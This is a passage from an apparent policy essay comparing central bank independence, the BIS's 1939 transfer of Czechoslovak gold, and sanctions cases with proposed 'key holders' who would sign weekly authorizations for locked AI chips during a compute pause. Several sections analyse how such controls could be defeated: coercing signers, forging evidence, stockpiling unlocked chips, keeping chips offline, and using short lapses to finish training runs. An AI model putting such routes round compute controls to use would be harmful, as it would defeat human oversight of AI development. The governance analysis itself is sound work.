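An override clause can affect decisions even if nobody ever uses it. In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann extended Rogoff's model of the conservative central banker by letting the government overrule the banker at a political cost. In the earlier numerical example, overruling the governor would reduce the government's loss by about 0.85 in an ordinary year and about 2.4 after the oil shock. If the political cost is 1.5, the government would overrule the governor after the shock but not in ordinary years. The governor foresees this and lets inflation rise after the shock to about 1.05 percent instead of 0.7, just enough that overruling is no longer worth the political cost. These figures ignore a small effect on expected inflation.

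In Lohmann's model this is a good result, because the governor becomes more flexible when flexibility is worth most. It would be more dangerous for a key holder. A governor can move partway toward what the government wants, but with a simple yes-or-no lock, a signer can avoid an override only by signing. An easy-to-use override could therefore end pauses without anyone using it.

One way to reduce this risk is to ensure that an override doesn't harm the signers personally. Past Bank of Canada governors have signaled that they would resign if they received a directive, according to MNI's *BOC Needs Better Legal Protection Of Its Autonomy-CD Howe*. The prospect of a resignation makes a directive more embarrassing for the government. But if signers resigned during a pause, governments could replace them, so it would be better for them to stay and disagree publicly.

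The procedure could also make an override harder. Kronick and colleagues considered allowing a government directive to the Bank of Canada only after the bank had missed its inflation target for some time. They preferred requiring the finance minister to put a motion to Parliament first, so that the opposition could debate it and financial markets could react. A public debate would protect a key holder less well than it protects a central bank, because markets would probably rise at the end of a pause. A high voting threshold would protect the key holder better.

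### Why should unelected people decide?

The democratic objection to independent central banks applies even when they make no mistakes. Milton Friedman, who blamed the Federal Reserve for much of the Great Depression and hated inflation, argued in 1962 against giving a few people so much power without political control. He thought policy would depend too much on who was in charge, and that an independent bank would give too much weight to the views of bankers. He wanted the legislature to set a fixed rule for the money supply.

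Perspectives Journal's *Bank of Canada Independence Vs. Accountability* also argues for stronger democratic oversight. In 2023, three Canadian premiers from three different parties wrote to the bank because they were worried about what high interest rates were doing to their provinces. The governor, Tiff Macklem, replied that they were putting the bank's independence at risk. To a critic, this looks like an official telling elected leaders that they may not object to a policy that hurts their voters.

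Defenders reply that elected legislatures created these banks, chose their goals and can change the law. A democracy can also bind itself, as it does when it lets judges decide cases. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody elected the governor, but only if politicians have set the goal and can change it. It is a weaker answer to Friedman's complaint about discretion. Openness doesn't help much there, because an official can fully explain a decision to people who cannot change it. Override clauses help because they leave the final decision with someone voters can dismiss.

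The objection is stronger for key holders. Canadians who dislike their central bank can vote for a party that promises to change it. A pause would stop data centers worldwide, including in countries that had never signed the treaty and whose companies had bought locked chips because no others were on sale. Voters in those countries could not dismiss anyone responsible for the pause.

Central banks do sometimes affect foreigners this way. When the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply around 1980, the cost of Latin America's dollar debts soared, which helped cause a decade of crisis there. Ecuador has used the dollar as its currency since 2000 and has no vote on American interest rates, but it chose the dollar and could drop it, while a country with no supplier of unlocked chips could not escape the lock. The better reply is that signing affects foreigners too. People in countries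 without an AI industry would share the danger if the chips kept running, and they have no vote on that today. This is a reason to give them a say, though it doesn't show that three small bodies should speak for them.

A treaty could let its member states jointly overrule the key holders. Counting states alone would be a poor measure of consent, because the least populous two-thirds of United Nations members contain less than a tenth of the world's people. It would be fairer to require the agreement of two-thirds of the member states, representing a majority of the members' combined population. Any state that bought locked chips could have the right to join the treaty.

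### An override that a chip would accept

Canada's law can simply require the bank to comply with a directive. Chips check only signatures, so overriding the key holders also requires a way to produce the signatures. If the treaty ordered the key holders to sign and one refused, the chips would stay off under a 3 of 3 threshold, even if the order was lawful.

Manufacturers could also build the chips to accept a separate override key. Engineers could split that key among, say, 21 member states, so that any 14 of them could sign together. States would vote for the override by helping to produce the signature, so no government could claim a majority it didn't have. Each signature would last a week, like an ordinary one, so the override would end unless the states renewed it. The population requirement would be harder to build in, although larger states could hold more shares of the key.

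The override key would restore the chips if one key holder stopped them wrongly or lost its key. But it would also be a second way to end a justified pause, and powerful governments would know exactly which 14 states to pressure. A time limit would help less than it does in monetary policy, because three months of badly chosen interest rates do limited damage, while three months of full computing power might be enough to finish training the model that caused the alarm. The treaty should therefore limit overrides to a total of perhaps four weeks a year and require a larger majority for them than for ordinary business.

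The override key could not start a pause, because the chips would go on accepting ordinary signatures. States that thought the key holders were signing wrongly would have to replace the signers or go to court.

### What would a signature prove?

Buterin's suggestion that chips should demand proof of publication would stop anyone from authorizing them secretly, because an unpublished signature wouldn't unlock anything. Under an arrangement like Britain's 1946 law, a minister might still give a secret order, but everyone would see the signature that followed. A public log would show when each key holder signed and who failed to, but much less about why.

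| What the log shows | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A valid signature from a key holder | Somebody used that key, and the signature existed by the time the log recorded it | Who used the key, why, and whether anyone forced them |
| No signature | The key holder published nothing that week | Whether the signers refused, lost the key or couldn't reach it |
| A signature from the override key | Enough shares of the override key were used | Whether the states acted freely |

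Web browsers face the same problem. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that signed the certificates browsers use to recognize websites, and issued a false one for Google. Browsers accepted it because the signature was valid. Google's Chrome browser now expects proof that public logs have recorded a certificate, which helps website owners find false ones. A key holder could watch the log in the same way for signatures that its signers never approved. To give the key holder time to react, the chips could wait a day after a signature is published before accepting it, and the key holder could cancel it during that day.

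The log would also make votes less secret. Signers could hide their individual votes, but everyone would know which key holder had refused, and a government could pressure that key holder. Under a 2 of 3 threshold, the key holders could instead produce one joint signature that shows only that two of them took part. This would protect a lone refuser, but it would also make a stolen key harder to notice. Separate signatures seem better for bodies that must account for their decisions.

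Key holders could publish a short reason with each signature, such as "no listed event" or "event under review". Reviewers could later compare it with the inspectors' reports, although a signer acting under threat would presumably choose the most ordinary reason. Some technology companies have tried to reveal secret government orders with a "warrant canary", a regular statement that they have received none, which they stop publishing when they receive one. Signers could make a similar statement every week. A government that understood the practice could order them to keep publishing it, so the statement would be most useful against a government reluctant to force officials to lie.

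## What does the Bank for International Settlements show about a body that answers to many states?

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) shows that states can protect a shared institution well from its host country, but that this protection doesn't help when somebody coerces the people who give the institution its orders. In March 1939, days after German troops occupied Prague, the BIS received a formally valid order to hand Czechoslovak gold to Germany's central bank, and carried it out on that basis.

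The BIS, in Basel, Switzerland, is a bank for central banks. They deposit part of their reserves there (the gold and foreign currency that countries keep for emergencies), and their governors meet there regularly. It is owned by 63 central banks, whose countries produce about 95 percent of the world's output. No single country controls it, so it is a useful comparison for an international key holder.

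### A bank that its host can't enter

Six governments agreed to create the BIS at The Hague in January 1930, mainly to handle the payments Germany owed after the First World War. The BIS's *Basic Texts* (2019), a collection of its founding documents, includes the treaty that Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan signed with Switzerland. Switzerland promised to give the bank a charter with the force of law and not to change it without the other six governments' agreement. The bank's statutes prevail over any conflicting Swiss law, even one passed later. The Swiss parliament therefore can't weaken the BIS by passing an ordinary law, as a government with a majority can often do to its own central bank.

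The founders also worked quickly, opening the bank in May 1930, eleven months after a committee of experts proposed it. The treaty initially ran for only fifteen years, so Switzerland could ratify it at once and complete the constitutional procedure for making it permanent afterward. International agreements usually take longer. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, 2020). States in a hurry to set up a key holder could copy the Hague method by starting with a few founders and a short first term.

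Central banks, not governments, own the BIS. The governors of the Belgian, British, French, German, Italian and American central banks always sit on its board and jointly appoint one more director. The board can elect up to eleven other governors. Ministers can't serve, and the BIS may not lend to governments. A government that wants something from the BIS therefore has to work through its central bank, which may refuse. States could appoint signers similarly, through their highest courts or science academies, but this would protect signers only in countries where those bodies are independent.

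Private investors also owned shares until 2001, when the BIS forced them to sell for 16,000 Swiss francs a share. Some took the bank to the standing tribunal that the 1930 agreement provided for, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bank for International Settlements (BIS) Arbitral Tribunal* records a public hearing in 2002. The tribunal accepted the forced sale but raised the price to almost 24,000 francs. The BIS therefore answers to an outside tribunal, although national courts can rarely act against it.

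A 1987 agreement with Switzerland sets out the bank's daily protections. Swiss officials can't enter its buildings without its consent, its archives are inviolable, and it polices its own premises. The general manager and some senior officials have the status of diplomats. All staff are immune from lawsuits and prosecution over their official acts, even after they leave. The general manager must waive an official's immunity if the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it wouldn't harm the bank. Most of these rules would suit a key holder, although the waiver rule relies on managers to act against their own colleagues.

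The agreement has gaps that would matter more for a key holder than for a bank. Switzerland keeps the right to take "all appropriate safeguards" for its own security, and a government under pressure could easily call the world's AI chips a security matter. Swiss staff can be called up for military service, although the bank may ask for an exemption, so a key holder should probably not employ signers from its host country. Either side can end the agreement with two years' notice. That would just cover the longest pause Buterin proposes, if the host didn't give notice before the pause began.

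The 1987 agreement also protects people only in Switzerland. A governor attending a board meeting in Basel is immune from arrest there, unless caught committing a crime, but may not have the same protection at home.

### How the BIS gave away Czechoslovakia's gold

In 1939 Czechoslovakia's central bank kept part of its gold with the BIS, which stored it at the Bank of England under the BIS's name. German troops occupied Prague on March 15. The next day Sir John Simon, the British finance minister, told Parliament that he had asked the Bank of England not to make exceptional transfers of Czechoslovak gold without consulting the government, according to Hansard (1939), the record of parliamentary debates.

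On March 18 two senior officials of the Czechoslovak bank, František Peroutka and Josef Malík, signed an order for the BIS to transfer the gold to the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. They acted under pressure, according to the postwar claims files used in Michálek's *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak Monetary Gold* (2017). But they had the authority to sign, so the order looked normal.

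The BIS then instructed the Bank of England, which moved almost all of the gold on March 21 and the rest the next day. According to an internal history by the Bank of England, the instruction referred only to numbered accounts, but its staff were fairly sure that one belonged to the Czechoslovak bank and believed that the other was the Reichsbank's. The gold weighed about 23 tonnes and was worth about £5.6 million. By March 31 the Reichsbank's account was empty. About £4 million of the gold had gone to the Belgian and Dutch central banks, and the rest had been sold in London.

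By March 22, the governor of the Bank of France had telephoned Montagu Norman, governor of the Bank of England, and proposed that they both ask the BIS not to move any Czechoslovak assets before its next board meeting. Norman refused because he thought it would be "wrong and dangerous" for the BIS if board members tried, for political reasons, to influence decisions that belonged to its president. The French government made its own request to Britain on March 24, as Simon later confirmed in Hansard, but the gold had already changed accounts by then.

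The public found out on May 19 from two London newspapers, according to the historian David Blaazer, quoted by the gold dealer BullionVault (2018). Hansard records that on May 23 the member of Parliament George Strauss asked whether the BIS had committed a "breach of trust" with the British government's help. The Wairarapa Times-Age's *Purely Technical* (1939) reported an interview in which Johan Beyen, the president of the BIS, called the transfer "a purely technical matter." He said that nobody had exerted pressure and that Swiss law didn't require the bank to examine whether the Czechoslovak bank's orders were legitimate. In June, according to Hansard, Simon told Parliament that the treaties of 1930 and 1936 on the bank's immunity prevented Britain from blocking such transfers, even by passing a law.

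Czechoslovakia lost more than 45 tonnes of gold in 1939 and 1940. The table compares the largest parts of that loss with gold that Britain protected.

| Where the gold was | Amount | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| London, in the BIS's name | 23 tonnes | Went to the Reichsbank in March 1939 |
| Switzerland and Belgium, in Swiss central bank and BIS accounts | 13 tonnes | Went to the Reichsbank after Germany took the Sudetenland, the Czechoslovak border region |
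| Prague, as coins | 6 tonnes | German officials took it to Berlin in June 1940 |
| London, in the Czechoslovak bank's own name | About 27 tonnes | Britain froze it |

Both London deposits were at the Bank of England. The main difference was that the gold held in the BIS's name had immunity and the other gold didn't. The immunity existed to keep governments from seizing what central banks had entrusted to the BIS, but here it stopped the only government that could have helped the owner.

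### Nobody's job to ask

Each bank in the chain checked only the step before its own. The BIS checked that the Czechoslovak bank had given the order, and the Bank of England checked that the BIS had given the instruction. The British government decided that it had no legal right to check anything. Several of the people involved suspected that Peroutka and Malík had not signed freely, but none of them thought it was their job to ask.

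Beyen's defense was also weaker than it sounded, because a bank may examine an order even when it isn't required to, and waiting until the next board meeting would have been a modest step. The BIS now says in its official history that the order "later transpired" to have been given under duress. That is generous to Beyen, since the occupation was front-page news and Britain had already started to block Czechoslovak assets when the order arrived.

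Norman's better argument was that if directors could stop an order because they disliked its political effects, every transfer would become a diplomatic dispute and no central bank could rely on the BIS. But whether an official signed freely is a narrower question than whether the result is good. Courts regularly set aside a contract because someone signed it under threat, without deciding whether its terms were fair.

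Time pressure made checking harder. On June 1, with Parliament already angry, the Bank of England delayed another BIS order, this time for gold the Reichsbank had shipped to London, because Simon wanted legal advice. When the BIS asked about the delay and said that payments were due the next day, the Bank of England went ahead without waiting for the advice. A key holder would have a deadline like this every week.

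Applying the case to compute keys is an inference. Signers would also receive formal messages, such as a notice that a state had replaced its signer, a vote to change the list of warning signs, or an inspector's report that a developer had fixed a problem. Any of these messages could be genuinely signed by the right person and still result from a threat.

A waiting period alone wouldn't solve the problem. Malík told the BIS about the pressure in a letter of October 13, 1939, after escaping to Paris, almost thirty weeks after he signed the order. No bank would hold up every transfer for that long. A better rule would rely on public facts. For example, a key holder could automatically suspend orders from a state whose capital was under foreign occupation or whose officials had just lost their posts in a coup. The content of an order can also be evidence of coercion, because few central banks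 would freely give their gold to an army that had just invaded.

This rule would let somebody decide that a government no longer speaks for its country, and states would try to use that power against their rivals. An outside tribunal like the one the BIS has should therefore make the decision. Until it ruled, the state's existing signers would stay in place and the old list of warning signs would still apply.

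That default works for orders about signers and rules, but not for the weekly signature. A bank that suspects coercion can freeze an account while it investigates, which usually does little harm. A key holder has no such option, because it can only sign or refuse. The best it can do is look for coercion before the week when it has to decide, for instance by meeting signers in person outside their home countries every month.

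### War, and a vote to close the bank

The BIS's founding charter protects its property "in time of peace and in time of war". Britain honored this protection when Czechoslovakia was the victim, but not when Britain itself was at war. In September 1939 the Treasury ordered the Bank of England to consult the Treasury before carrying out any BIS order, and said it would approve only those unlikely to help the enemy. According to the Bank of England's history, Norman objected that just three months earlier the government's own lawyers had treated the immunity as binding.

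The BIS declared itself neutral and stopped holding board meetings, but kept paying its debts and collecting what others owed it. Germany paid most of the interest on its old loans in gold. The BIS later learned that Germany had looted 3.7 tonnes of this gold from the Belgian and Dutch central banks and melted it down to hide where it came from. A proper stamp on a gold bar did not guarantee that the gold was legitimate, just as a proper signature does not guarantee that an order is. The BIS returned the 3.7 tonnes in 1948.

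In July 1944 the Allied conference at Bretton Woods, which designed the postwar monetary system, called for the liquidation of the BIS "at the earliest possible moment". According to the BIS's history, the delegates thought it would have no useful role once the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank existed. This was probably only part of the reason, since the Bank of England's account describes continuing hostility over the Czechoslovak gold. The account also cites a newspaper report in which Harry Dexter White, the American official behind the new institutions, called the BIS German-controlled.

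The BIS survived because European central bankers lobbied for it and found it useful. By early 1948 the resolution had lapsed in practice. In 1950 eighteen European countries made the BIS the agent for their new payments union. Each month the union added up what each country owed the others, so that they could trade without paying each debt separately. Legal protection also helped. Under the present statutes, only a three-quarters majority at the general meeting, where normally only central banks vote, can close the bank, so a conference of finance ministers can't close it by passing a resolution.

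A key holder might find it harder than the BIS did to recover from a scandal of this size. One country lost its property in the gold affair, but the BIS still offered services that other countries wanted. A key holder offers only one service, and states that no longer trusted it would have little reason to give it another chance.

Czechoslovakia waited much longer, until 1982, for its share of the gold that the Allies recovered in Germany. It had a recognized claim, but the United States blocked the return.

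### Argentina, Russia and mBridge

In the Argentine case, the BIS's immunity worked as its founders intended. Argentina stopped paying much of its foreign debt in 2001, and some investment funds refused the reduced payments it later offered. In 2009 two of them, NML Capital and EM Limited, tried to seize money that Argentina's central bank had deposited with the BIS. Switzerland's highest court rejected the claim in July 2010 because of the BIS's immunity. The BIS's statutes exempt deposits from seizure anywhere in the world unless the BIS agrees.

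The creditors believed that Argentina had moved reserves to the BIS in Basel to keep them out of reach, but its motives are not on record. The timing fits their view, although many central banks use BIS deposits simply because they are safe and easy to withdraw. Argentina's money in New York was less secure. Creditors tied up about $105 million there at the end of 2005, and an appeals court freed it only in 2011.

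In 2022 the BIS dropped its old idea of neutrality. After Russia invaded Ukraine, it announced in March that it had suspended the Russian central bank's access to all its services and meetings. Its stated reason was that it would follow sanctions where they applied and would not let anyone use it to get around them.

The statutes contain no procedure for suspending a member. Two features of the BIS's design may explain why it felt it had to act against Russia anyway, though this is an inference. All six central banks with permanent board seats are from countries that had imposed sanctions on Russia. The BIS must also give a central bank the chance to object before carrying out an operation in that bank's currency, so it could hardly have continued to serve Russia in dollars or euros against the wishes of the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank.

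The BIS's reasons for leaving mBridge are harder to establish. The project built a platform that lets banks pay each other across borders in central bank digital currencies, without using dollar accounts in the United States. The BIS developed it with the central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, and Saudi Arabia's central bank joined in 2024. On October 31, 2024, Agustín Carstens, then general manager of the BIS, said the BIS was leaving because the project was mature enough for its partners to run. He denied that it had failed or that politics had played a part. He also said that mBridge wasn't the payment system that Russia and its partners in the BRICS group wanted, and that BIS projects must not help anyone evade sanctions.

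Many observers inferred that the BIS was worried about sanctions or American displeasure. A week earlier, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had hosted a BRICS summit where he promoted alternatives to the dollar. The timing is suggestive, but mBridge had reached its first working version that June, a natural point for a developer to hand over a project. Both explanations could be true, and outsiders can't tell because the BIS doesn't publish its internal discussions.

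The mBridge partners continued without the BIS, which had no power to close the platform. Under a 3-of-3 threshold, a key holder that withdrew for similar reasons would stop every locked chip. A treaty would therefore have to forbid sudden withdrawal, or require a departing key holder to keep signing until a successor took over.

### Whose government has the vault?

The sanctions of 2022 also showed that a country can lose access to reserves it keeps abroad. Within days of the invasion, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others blocked the Russian central bank's access to about $300 billion, nearly half of its reserves. Russia could still use the gold in its own vaults and the money it held in China, so its control of each asset depended on where the asset was held.

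Most of the frozen money, more than €180 billion, is at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and governments. Russia's bonds there matured and turned into cash, which earned about €7 billion in interest in 2024. The EU decided that year to use most of the profits for Ukraine, and the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion, to be repaid from such profits. In December 2025 the EU made its freeze open-ended, where before it had to be renewed every six months. EU leaders also considered lending the frozen money itself to Ukraine, but Belgium objected because it feared lawsuits and Russian retaliation. They agreed to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead. Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in a Moscow court.

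Many governments and lawyers regard the freeze as a justified response to an illegal war, and they may well be right. The case matters to a key holder because Euroclear's staff had to obey the law where they worked, even though they had no quarrel with Russia.

A custodian's government can also decide whose orders the custodian follows. Britain stopped recognizing Nicolás Maduro as Venezuela's president in 2019, and two rival boards then claimed the Venezuelan central bank's gold in London. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that judges had to accept the government's decision about whom to recognize as president. The BIS was involved in a similar case in 2022, when the United States moved $3.5 billion of Afghanistan's reserves from New York into a new Swiss foundation with an account at the BIS. The foundation's trustees include an American official, and the central bank that the Taliban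 now run has no say. The BIS said it would only carry out the trustees' instructions.

A host that freezes another country's reserves does itself fairly little harm, at least at first. But a host that locked the signers of compute keys out of their building under a 3 of 3 threshold would stop its own data centers along with everyone else's. A country with a large AI industry would hesitate to do this, but a country with almost none would lose much less. States should therefore not assume that a small, neutral host without an AI industry is the safest choice.

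Belgium resisted mainly because it would have borne the legal risk while all of Europe shared the benefit. The BIS's agreement with Switzerland handles part of this problem by stating that Switzerland takes on no international responsibility for what the bank does. A treaty on compute keys could go further by making all members share the cost of any lawsuit or trade retaliation against a host. That would make it easier for the host to leave the key holder alone.

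### Would the BIS make a good template?

The BIS was founded to collect German reparations, which Germany stopped paying within about two years. It survived that, a world war and the resolution to close it, mostly by doing technical jobs that its members needed and by giving their governors a private place to talk. The governors who prepared Europe's monetary union met there from 1964 to 1993. The Basel Committee, which the BIS hosts, has written the international standards for bank safety since 1974.

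None of this work lets the BIS impose anything on a country. The Basel standards have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. The statutes require the bank's operations to conform to the monetary policy of the central banks concerned, and a central bank can veto an operation in its own market. A key holder bound by the same rule could never start a pause, because any country with data centers could veto it. The BIS's long life is therefore weak evidence that a body able to stop entire industries would last as long.

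Cihon and colleagues describe a general problem for international bodies, which is that strict treaties tend to attract few members and treaties that everybody signs tend to be weak. They expect an AI institution either to restrict its membership "to have teeth" or to accept weak rules in order to include everyone. The BIS took the second path. Key holders would need a body with both strict rules and wide membership, since a pause that left out either the United States or China would achieve little.

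The board is another reason for caution. Belgium and Italy still have permanent seats because they were among the founders in 1930, while China, which joined much later, depends on election. At least four of the six permanent members must support any change to the statutes, so three can block reform. Cihon and colleagues warn that international institutions are often slow to adapt for reasons like this. A treaty on compute keys should probably require a review of its permanent seats every ten years or so, because nobody knows which countries will lead in AI by then.

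It isn't clear that a key holder should be long-lived either. The BIS found new work when its first job disappeared, and it did no harm by staying open. A key holder that lost its purpose would still be able to stop the world's AI chips, and its staff would have reason to look for new uses for that power. Buterin calls the pause a stopgap, so his key holders could have a fixed closing date that only a large majority of states could extend, and the chips could be built to stop needing signatures after that date.

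The BIS's legal arrangements are a more useful model than its role. Its *Overview* lists offices or research centers in Hong Kong, Mexico City, Singapore, London, Stockholm, Toronto, Paris and Frankfurt, and separate legal texts cover the bank's status in each country. A key holder that split its key among several countries could use similar agreements to make each site inviolable under local law. If any three of five sites could sign together, a government that broke its agreement and seized one site couldn't stop the others from signing.

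## How would pressure on a key holder differ from pressure on a central bank?

Governments nearly always push central banks toward easier money, but a key holder would face pressure both to sign and to refuse. If a key holder couldn't sign, the chips would stop working, whereas a central bank that can't reach a decision just leaves its interest rate where it was. The stakes would probably be higher too, since armies would use the chips, and even the Federal Reserve let the Treasury set interest rates when the United States went to war.

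### Pressure from both sides

More than 90 percent of the political pressure that Binder recorded was for easier money, and 39 percent of the central banks in her sample came under pressure at least once after 2010. In *Quantifying Political Pressure on Central Banks*, Baretti, Collodel and Zacché (2026) counted 579 occasions between 1988 and 2025 when a serving official or member of Congress publicly pressed the Federal Reserve. On 508 of them, or 88 percent, the speaker wanted easier money. Calls for tighter money clustered around the Fed's bond purchases in 2010 and the inflation of 2022, which reached 9 percent.

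Pressure is easier to guard against when it comes from only one direction. Rogoff's conservative central banker, who dislikes inflation more than the public does, is a useful safeguard because the pressure is known to be toward higher inflation. If a key holder faces pressure both to sign and to refuse, a similar safeguard against one adds to the other. Very fearful signers might resist pressure to sign, but a hostile intelligence service could more easily trick them into refusing, for example with forged evidence that a model had escaped from a laboratory.

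Outsiders would also find it harder to tell whether a key holder was independent. When the Federal Reserve kept rates high against President Trump's wishes, few people suspected that a foreign government had ordered it to. If a key holder refused to sign when the United States wanted it to, it would immediately be accused of working for China, and its defenders could do little to disprove this while the evidence for the pause was still secret.

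### What the signing threshold does

Suppose someone presses all three key holders and each gives way with an invented probability of 0.1, independently of the others. Under 3 of 3, a wrongful halt, in which the chips stop although nothing has met the conditions for a pause, needs only one key holder to give way. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 percent. A wrongful continuation, in which the chips keep running when they should stop, needs all three to give way, and the chance of that is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent.

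Under 2 of 3, both mistakes need two key holders to give way. The chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7 percent, and the chance that all three do adds another 0.1 percent. The total is 2.8 percent for each mistake. The same method gives the figures for five key holders:

| Signing threshold | Chance of a wrongful halt | Chance of wrongful continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% |
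| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Moving from 2 of 3 to 3 of 3 cuts the chance of wrongful continuation by 2.7 points and raises the chance of a wrongful halt by 24.3 points. If both kinds of attempt are equally common, 3 of 3 is better only if wrongful continuation does more than nine times as much damage as a wrongful halt. It might well, since a halt of a few weeks is expensive but a catastrophe could be far worse. However, attempts to force a halt could be more common. If somebody tried to force one every year, and a real reason for a pause came up once a decade, wrongful continuation would have to do more than ninety times as much damage.

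In this arithmetic, requiring 4 of 5 key holders is better on both counts than requiring 3 of 3. But states would have to find five bodies that could each resist pressure, and even three might be hard to find.

These figures count a pause as one decision, but a one-year pause would take at least 52. If key holders wrongly signed in 5 of those weeks, they would still cut the locked chips' output for the year by about 90 percent, the low end of what Buterin wants, whereas a wrongful halt would do damage from the first day. The lapse would defeat the pause, however, if a developer needed only those five weeks to finish a training run.

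### One power and three key holders

The assumption that key holders give way independently is probably the weakest part of this calculation. If there is also a 5 percent chance that one power puts enough pressure on all three at once that they all give way, the chance of wrongful continuation under 3 of 3 becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 percent, roughly fifty times the earlier figure. Under 2 of 3, it rises from 2.8 to about 7.7 percent. Adding more key holders wouldn't bring it below 5 percent as long as the same power could pressure all of them.

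A powerful state could put pressure on key holders without going near their buildings. In 2025 the United States imposed financial sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court and several of its judges, who came from different countries. Banks outside the United States often comply with such sanctions because they need access to dollars, so signers in three cities could lose their bank accounts in the same week. The court kept working, which suggests that people can resist this kind of pressure, at least for a while. A treaty could help if member states promised to pay signers in the states' own currencies and to forbid their banks from obeying foreign sanctions against signers.

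Choosing key holders that depend on different powers would help more. If one relied on the United States, one on China and one on neither, no government could easily press all three. But the United States and China might want the same thing. If each feared that the other would gain from a pause, each could press its own key holder to sign, even without an agreement between them. The third key holder could then keep the chips off by itself under a 3-of-3 rule, but not under a 2-of-3 rule. This is the best argument for requiring all three signatures, but it depends on the third key holder being able to resist pressure from both governments.

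### A halt as a weapon

The all-or-nothing signature in *d/acc* discourages governments from stopping the chips to hurt a rival, because their own chips would stop too. If one country had 40 percent of the world's locked computing power and its rival had 30 percent, the first country would lose more computing power in a halt than its rival would. A halt would therefore be a poor weapon for either of them in ordinary times.

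A halt would be a better weapon for a state with few locked chips. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 95 percent of the world's computing power is in locked chips, and that a state owns 3 percent of the world's total, with 1 point in locked chips and 2 in unlocked ones. During a halt it would lose only a third of its own capacity, and it would have 2 of the 5 points still running, or 40 percent.

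Export controls could create states like this. If the United States refuses to sell advanced chips to a country, that country has little to lose when those chips stop and a strong reason to make its own without a lock. Buterin criticizes export controls for assuming that "we trust our side, but not the other side". The more practical problem for a key holder is that every country shut out of the market for locked chips would lose its reason to keep them running.

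A state with many locked chips might accept losing them for a short time if it chose the date. A government planning an invasion could train its forces to manage without data centers, then block the signature in the week of the attack. Its opponent would lose the same tools without having prepared. If two of three key holders must sign, the attacker would need to sway two of them in secret, because a sudden effort to stop the world's chips would be a warning.

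### When nobody decides

If a central bank's committee can't meet, the last interest rate it set remains in force. Staff keep paying banks that rate on their deposits, and commerce continues. An unchanged rate does harm when inflation is rising, but the harm builds over months, which leaves time to fill the empty seats.

A key holder has no such protection in Buterin's design. Under a 3-of-3 rule, a government that wants the chips to stop could therefore start a legal dispute over who the signers are, without having to persuade any of them.

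In the first attempt to remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve's board, 44 weeks passed between President Trump's letter and the Supreme Court's ruling. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates eight times a year, so it made about seven decisions in that time, all of which the other members could have made without her. A key holder who had to sign every week would have had to produce 44 signatures. If the rules required every signer's agreement, locking one of them out of the building would have stopped the chips.

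Courts can hurry when there is one deadline. On September 15, 2025, the day before the Federal Reserve's next rate-setting meeting began, an appeals court refused to suspend the order protecting Cook, according to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group. Courts can't move that fast every week for a key holder who signs weekly. The trial judge's first order in Cook's case took fifteen days, and two weekly signatures would have fallen due in that time.

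Designers could reverse the default so that the chips ran unless the key holders signed an order to stop. A missing signature would then do no harm, but a developer could ignore a pause by keeping its chips offline, where the order would never reach them. Requiring a weekly signature avoids this problem because chips stop when they don't receive one.

A compromise would treat a missing signature differently from a refusal. Each signature could keep the chips running for four weeks, but the key holders could end that period at once by publishing a signed refusal. A body that had lost its key or its signers would then have up to four weeks to recover, and a developer that blocked the refusal from reaching its chips would gain four weeks at most. Those weeks might matter in an emergency, so states would have to weigh them against the damage from accidental halts. They would also have to decide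 how many key holders must agree to a refusal. If one could refuse alone, a single captured body could still halt the chips.

### Armies and exits

A government that disagrees with its central bank about interest rates can usually tolerate the result. An army that used locked chips to sort satellite images, intercept messages or plan supplies would find it much harder to accept a pause in their use. Intelligence agencies would also object, and they would have more ways than a finance ministry to make key holders change their minds.

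Buterin still wants the lock to bind armies, and he argues that any limits should apply to everyone "on an equal footing". He rejects a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to race ahead and then force China to sign a limit on its computing power. He considers this risky because it combines an arms race with the dangers of one dominant power. Equal treatment is fairer, but it would give every major army the same reason to oppose the lock.

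Governments would probably ask to exempt their militaries as a condition of joining. The standard inspection agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a precedent, since it lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection to fuel submarines. If military chips were 2 percent of the world's computing power, a pause that exempted them could still cut the total by more than 90 percent. But the organizations that worry Buterin most would control the exempt chips.

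States could also leave a treaty on compute keys. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Leaving the compute treaty wouldn't unlock any chips, so a state would need unlocked ones first. Few countries can make advanced chips, and a new factory takes years to build, but a government could start during normal times, when keeping a hidden stock wouldn't slow it down and inspectors would find the stock hard to detect.

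The largest difference from money is that rival governments would have more reason to copy a seizure of the keys. A government that takes over its central bank mainly raises prices for its own citizens, and its rivals have little reason to do the same, although countries did compete to devalue their currencies in the 1930s. A government with unlocked chips gains on its rivals every week that a pause lasts, so each rival has a reason to build its own secret stock, even if it would prefer a pause that everyone respected. Elsewhere in *d/acc*, Buterin warns that slowing technology is unstable because whoever cheats most gets ahead. He gives nuclear non-proliferation as an example of restraint that has worked so far. He doesn't expect such strategies to work forever, but a pause of one or two years wouldn't require that.

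### The Federal Reserve in two wars

A defender of the comparison could reply that central banks have dealt with national emergencies too, and that many kept some independence through wars. The Federal Reserve is a good test because it faced two wars within ten years, giving way to the government in one and resisting it in the other.

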